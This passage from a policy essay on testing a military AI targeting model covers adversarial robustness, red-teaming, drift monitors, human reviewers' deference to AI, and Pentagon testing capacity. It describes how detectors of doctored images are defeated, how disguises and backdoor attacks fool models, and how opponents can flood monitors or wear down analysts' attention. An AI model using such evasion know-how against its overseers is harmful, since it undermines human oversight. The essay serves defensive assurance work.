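DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program, announced in 2025, is closer to what the launcher model needs. DARPA wants a team that can attack complete military systems by combining physical tricks, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare. It has published more about its aims and plans than about measured results, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the approach works.

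### Monitors that warn when conditions change

A monitor compares incoming data with the tested range and warns the analyst when the data fall outside it. Much of this monitoring is simple, since the aircraft records the camera angle, a weather report shows whether there is snow, and a counter tracks how many nominations each analyst receives.

Other monitors check whether the picture itself is unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. An opponent can attack the monitor along with the model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) designed attacks that defeated all ten of the published methods they tested for spotting doctored images.

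*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. Tramèr proved that a detector that reliably catches changes up to a given size could, in principle, be turned into a classifier that resists changes half that size. The classifier would be far too slow to use, but the proof is useful for checking published claims. For 11 of the 13 detectors he examined, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known.

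These results mainly concern small changes to pixels. A monitor may do better against a garish printed patch, and Braunegg and colleagues could often flag their patches as unusual. It will do much worse against a launcher disguised as a delivery truck, because a good disguise looks like an ordinary input. The army can therefore rely on monitors to detect snow and odd camera angles, but much less to detect deception.

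Testers can check a monitor by making the model fail on purpose. The National Academies suggest simulating a backdoor attack and seeing whether the monitor detects the drop in performance. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adds that an opponent may flood a system with junk data or send it queries that make monitoring more expensive. An opponent could also light smoky fires near a road every morning until analysts ignore the monitor's warnings.

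### A fallback that works without the model

If the army switches the model off at every warning, the opponent can use smoke to disable it. The fallback therefore has to be good enough to use during an attack. If the drones take 4,000 photographs a day and the analysts can examine only 1,000 without the model, commanders have to decide beforehand which roads matter most.

People may also lose the skills that the fallback depends on. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the drop. Still, it would be sensible for analysts to work without the model one day a week, both to stay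 in practice and to measure regularly how well they do alone.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Evidence from medicine suggests that reviewers can miss many of a model's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions for rating mammograms, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
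|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose the launcher model wrongly nominates 2% of large civilian vehicles. If analysts catch 90% of these errors, they pass on 0.2% of such vehicles, and the claim holds easily. If they catch only 45.5%, as the most experienced radiologists did, they pass on about 1.1%, and the claim fails. The comparison is rough, since the radiologists chose from a scale of categories and a launcher may be easier to recognise than a tumour. But the army can't assume a 90% catch rate without measuring it.

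Analysts who review a model's nominations may become careless as the model improves, because they rarely see a wrong one. In Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching pictures of baggage for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in a hundred did.

Deference also varies with experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries, drawn from the public rather than the military, identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little experience deferred too much, and the effect levelled off among the most experienced. It is also uncertain whether analysts defer more or less when an opponent is deceiving the model. The National Academies found in 2023 that it was not well understood how attacks affect people and AI working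 together.

Analysts could record their own judgement before seeing the model's label. The army could also mix in nominations it knows to be false, as airport scanners do with images of fake weapons, and measure how many the analysts catch. Both methods take time. Kane and Chaudhry point out that US targeting doctrine requires positive identification, an estimate of civilian harm and a legal review before a strike, and that these checks work only if people have time to do them properly.

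### Testing each version against people

Before adopting version 5, the army should compare analysts working alone, the model alone, and analysts using the model, all on the same cases. It needs all three results because a more accurate model can still make the combined result worse if analysts trust it too much.

The most informative cases are those on which the results differ. Suppose analysts with the model are right and analysts alone are wrong on 30 of 300 cases, and the reverse happens on 10. If both were equally accurate, chance would produce a split this uneven less than one time in 400. The army should then repeat the comparison with the opposing team's best tricks, because a version 5 that improves results on ordinary photographs could worsen them on staged ones.

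Kane and Chaudhry would likewise not use a model for targeting work unless it has been compared with analysts. They want the comparison to use classified operational data and run at the speed of real operations.

### What the official documents ask for

Four official or semi-official documents cover parts of this programme. The Pentagon's tailoring guide advises the people who review AI systems for security. The framework by Kapusta and colleagues, several of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, sets out how to build an assurance case. Britain's *JSP 936* (2024), a Ministry of Defence directive, applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs American agencies.

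| Document | Opponents | Failure | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense guide, advisory | Test in a realistic contested or simulated setting | Monitor, and prepare to return to an earlier model | Assess each new model's security, usually without a new authorisation |
| Kapusta and colleagues, a proposal | Attack the system and test its robustness | Investigate incidents and reduce harm | Reassess after major changes |
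| JSP 936, binding on the ministry | Keep systems secure in military use | Keep performance within set limits | Test regularly, especially as systems learn or move to new settings |
| White House memorandum, binding on agencies | Stop opponents and companies from disabling or degrading systems | Test and verify, with few details | Allow no material change without government knowledge and approval |

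Despite the dispute over speed, all four documents treat attack as part of the problem, and none treats a single test before release as enough. But the three American documents set no error rate. That is reasonable for general rules, since a travel form and a target list need different thresholds, but someone still has to choose figures such as the 1% and the 80%.

The tailoring guide also has a gap where guidance is most needed for the launcher model. It leaves performance standards to other documents and states that the officials who authorise a system are not responsible for how well the model works. These officials can even accept the risk of not monitoring a system if they document and justify the decision.

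The presidential memorandum is stronger on updates. Its approval rule gives the government good grounds to demand version pinning. It defines robustness as maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", which no finite set of tests can establish in general. A more achievable aim would be for the system to warn its users and switch to the fallback in such conditions. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", but its public text never uses the term again.

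The memorandum's public text calls for frontier models "without delay" but does not contain the one-month deadline that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to it. However, the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

### Who would do the testing

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation seems the natural office for such trials. A 2023 directive requires it to judge whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have been tested in realistic conditions, including against enemy action. But the launcher model only advises an analyst, so the directive may not cover it.

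Hegseth's order of 27 May 2025 cut this office from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication may well have existed, but other test offices often belong to the services buying the system.

The Pentagon's AI office has staffing problems too. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that oversees responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised positions in February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, gives the department's own count of its AI uses that month as 378. Kane and Chaudhry add that the unit had begun work on clearer testing procedures in the spring before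 losing staff to buyouts and the return-to-office order.

If ten people spend two weeks attacking each version of a system, and the supplier releases four versions a year, that system needs 80 person-weeks of work a year, or nearly two full-time people. If a tenth of the 378 uses needed such trials, the Pentagon would need roughly 65 people for them. That is more than the whole operational test office has left, and the office also oversees testing of ships, aircraft and missiles.

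In the FY2026 defence act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up three bodies, which Kane and Chaudhry describe as a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee. They wrote in August that the Pentagon had established none of them, but the public record supports this only in part. The subcommittee is probably the act's steering committee on advanced AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found nothing public by 30 June to show whether that committee had met its April deadline, and noted that the act does not require the department to announce it. No public report shows that the evaluation team exists either, but the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that the department missed a deadline.

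Meeting the deadlines would still have produced few tests by now. Section 1533, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), required the evaluation team to be in place by 1 June 2026, but gives it until June 2027 to write a framework and gives the department until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year, so Maven easily qualifies but a launcher detector used by 40 analysts would not. The sandbox task force is mainly meant to help staff learn, experiment and build, and does not have to run attacks.

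The presidential memorandum called for standard testing methods within 120 days (by 3 October), and for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Officials may keep the methods secret, so the public can't tell whether they met that deadline.

Specialists outside government also see a shortage. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners. Its foreword, by retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, describes agreement that the government lacks dedicated, independent testing capacity. The Future of Life Institute, where Chaudhry works, supported the survey, so the survey is not fully independent confirmation of his article. Both sources accept that expertise exists. Kane and Chaudhry suggest building on MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering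 Institute, which already do classified evaluations.

### Does the delay cost more lives than the tests save?

A commander might object that launchers will keep killing soldiers while testers paint buses to test the model. The objection is serious, but it often leaves out the soldiers who die when an untested model misses launchers that the enemy has learned to hide from it.

Suppose ten launchers come into view each day of a 38-day campaign. The old version finds 80% of them and the new one 85%, so waiting two weeks for a trial would mean missing about seven more launchers. Suppose also that the new version may have a weakness that would let the enemy hide five more launchers a day, or 190 over the campaign. If the trial would certainly find the weakness and the old version doesn't share it, the wait is worthwhile when the chance of such a weakness is above about 4%. If the enemy would need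 half the campaign to discover the weakness, that threshold rises to about 7%. Counting civilians struck by mistake would lower both thresholds.

The army can also shorten the wait. Collecting and labelling the first 400 vehicles is most of the work, and later versions can reuse them if the army keeps them secret. Kapusta and colleagues argue that separate safety, security and performance offices often repeat one another's tests, and that sharing evidence would save time. During the trial, the new model could sort photographs so analysts see the most likely launchers first and still check the rest as usual. Kane and Chaudhry plausibly expect good testing to speed up adoption, because soldiers avoid tools they don't trust, but they offer no measurement of this effect.

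As with missile defence, the objection is strongest when a country is already under attack and has no working alternative. Basumallik and colleagues describe a related case in which Congress, through the act, requires the department to weigh slower development against lower security risks when it sets AI security rules for contractors.

### Commercial habits worth keeping

Continuous monitoring is as useful in military deployment as in commercial deployment, provided it records enough detail. The record for each target nomination should include the model version, the photograph, the analyst's first judgement and the final decision. Investigators could then determine whether a model contributed to a strike, which the US military could not do after the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

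Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, also suit a contested environment because they reward people for thinking like an opponent. In the 2016 Hack the Pentagon programme, more than 1,400 people signed up to test public military websites, and they found 138 valid flaws for about $150,000 in total. The Pentagon's AI office later had more than 200 medical staff and analysts test chatbots for military medicine, and they reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. The army can't give outsiders a secret launcher detector, but it could offer a week's leave to any soldier who fools the analysts with a bus. A bounty won't match a hostile state's effort, so it should supplement the opposing team's trials.

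Fast patching is still right for the ordinary software around the model, because attackers can exploit a known vulnerability the same day. The tailoring guide mentions containers, which package software so that operators can restore an earlier version. The army could install an urgent fix, rerun the model on its 400 known vehicles overnight, and restore the earlier version if the model's answers changed.
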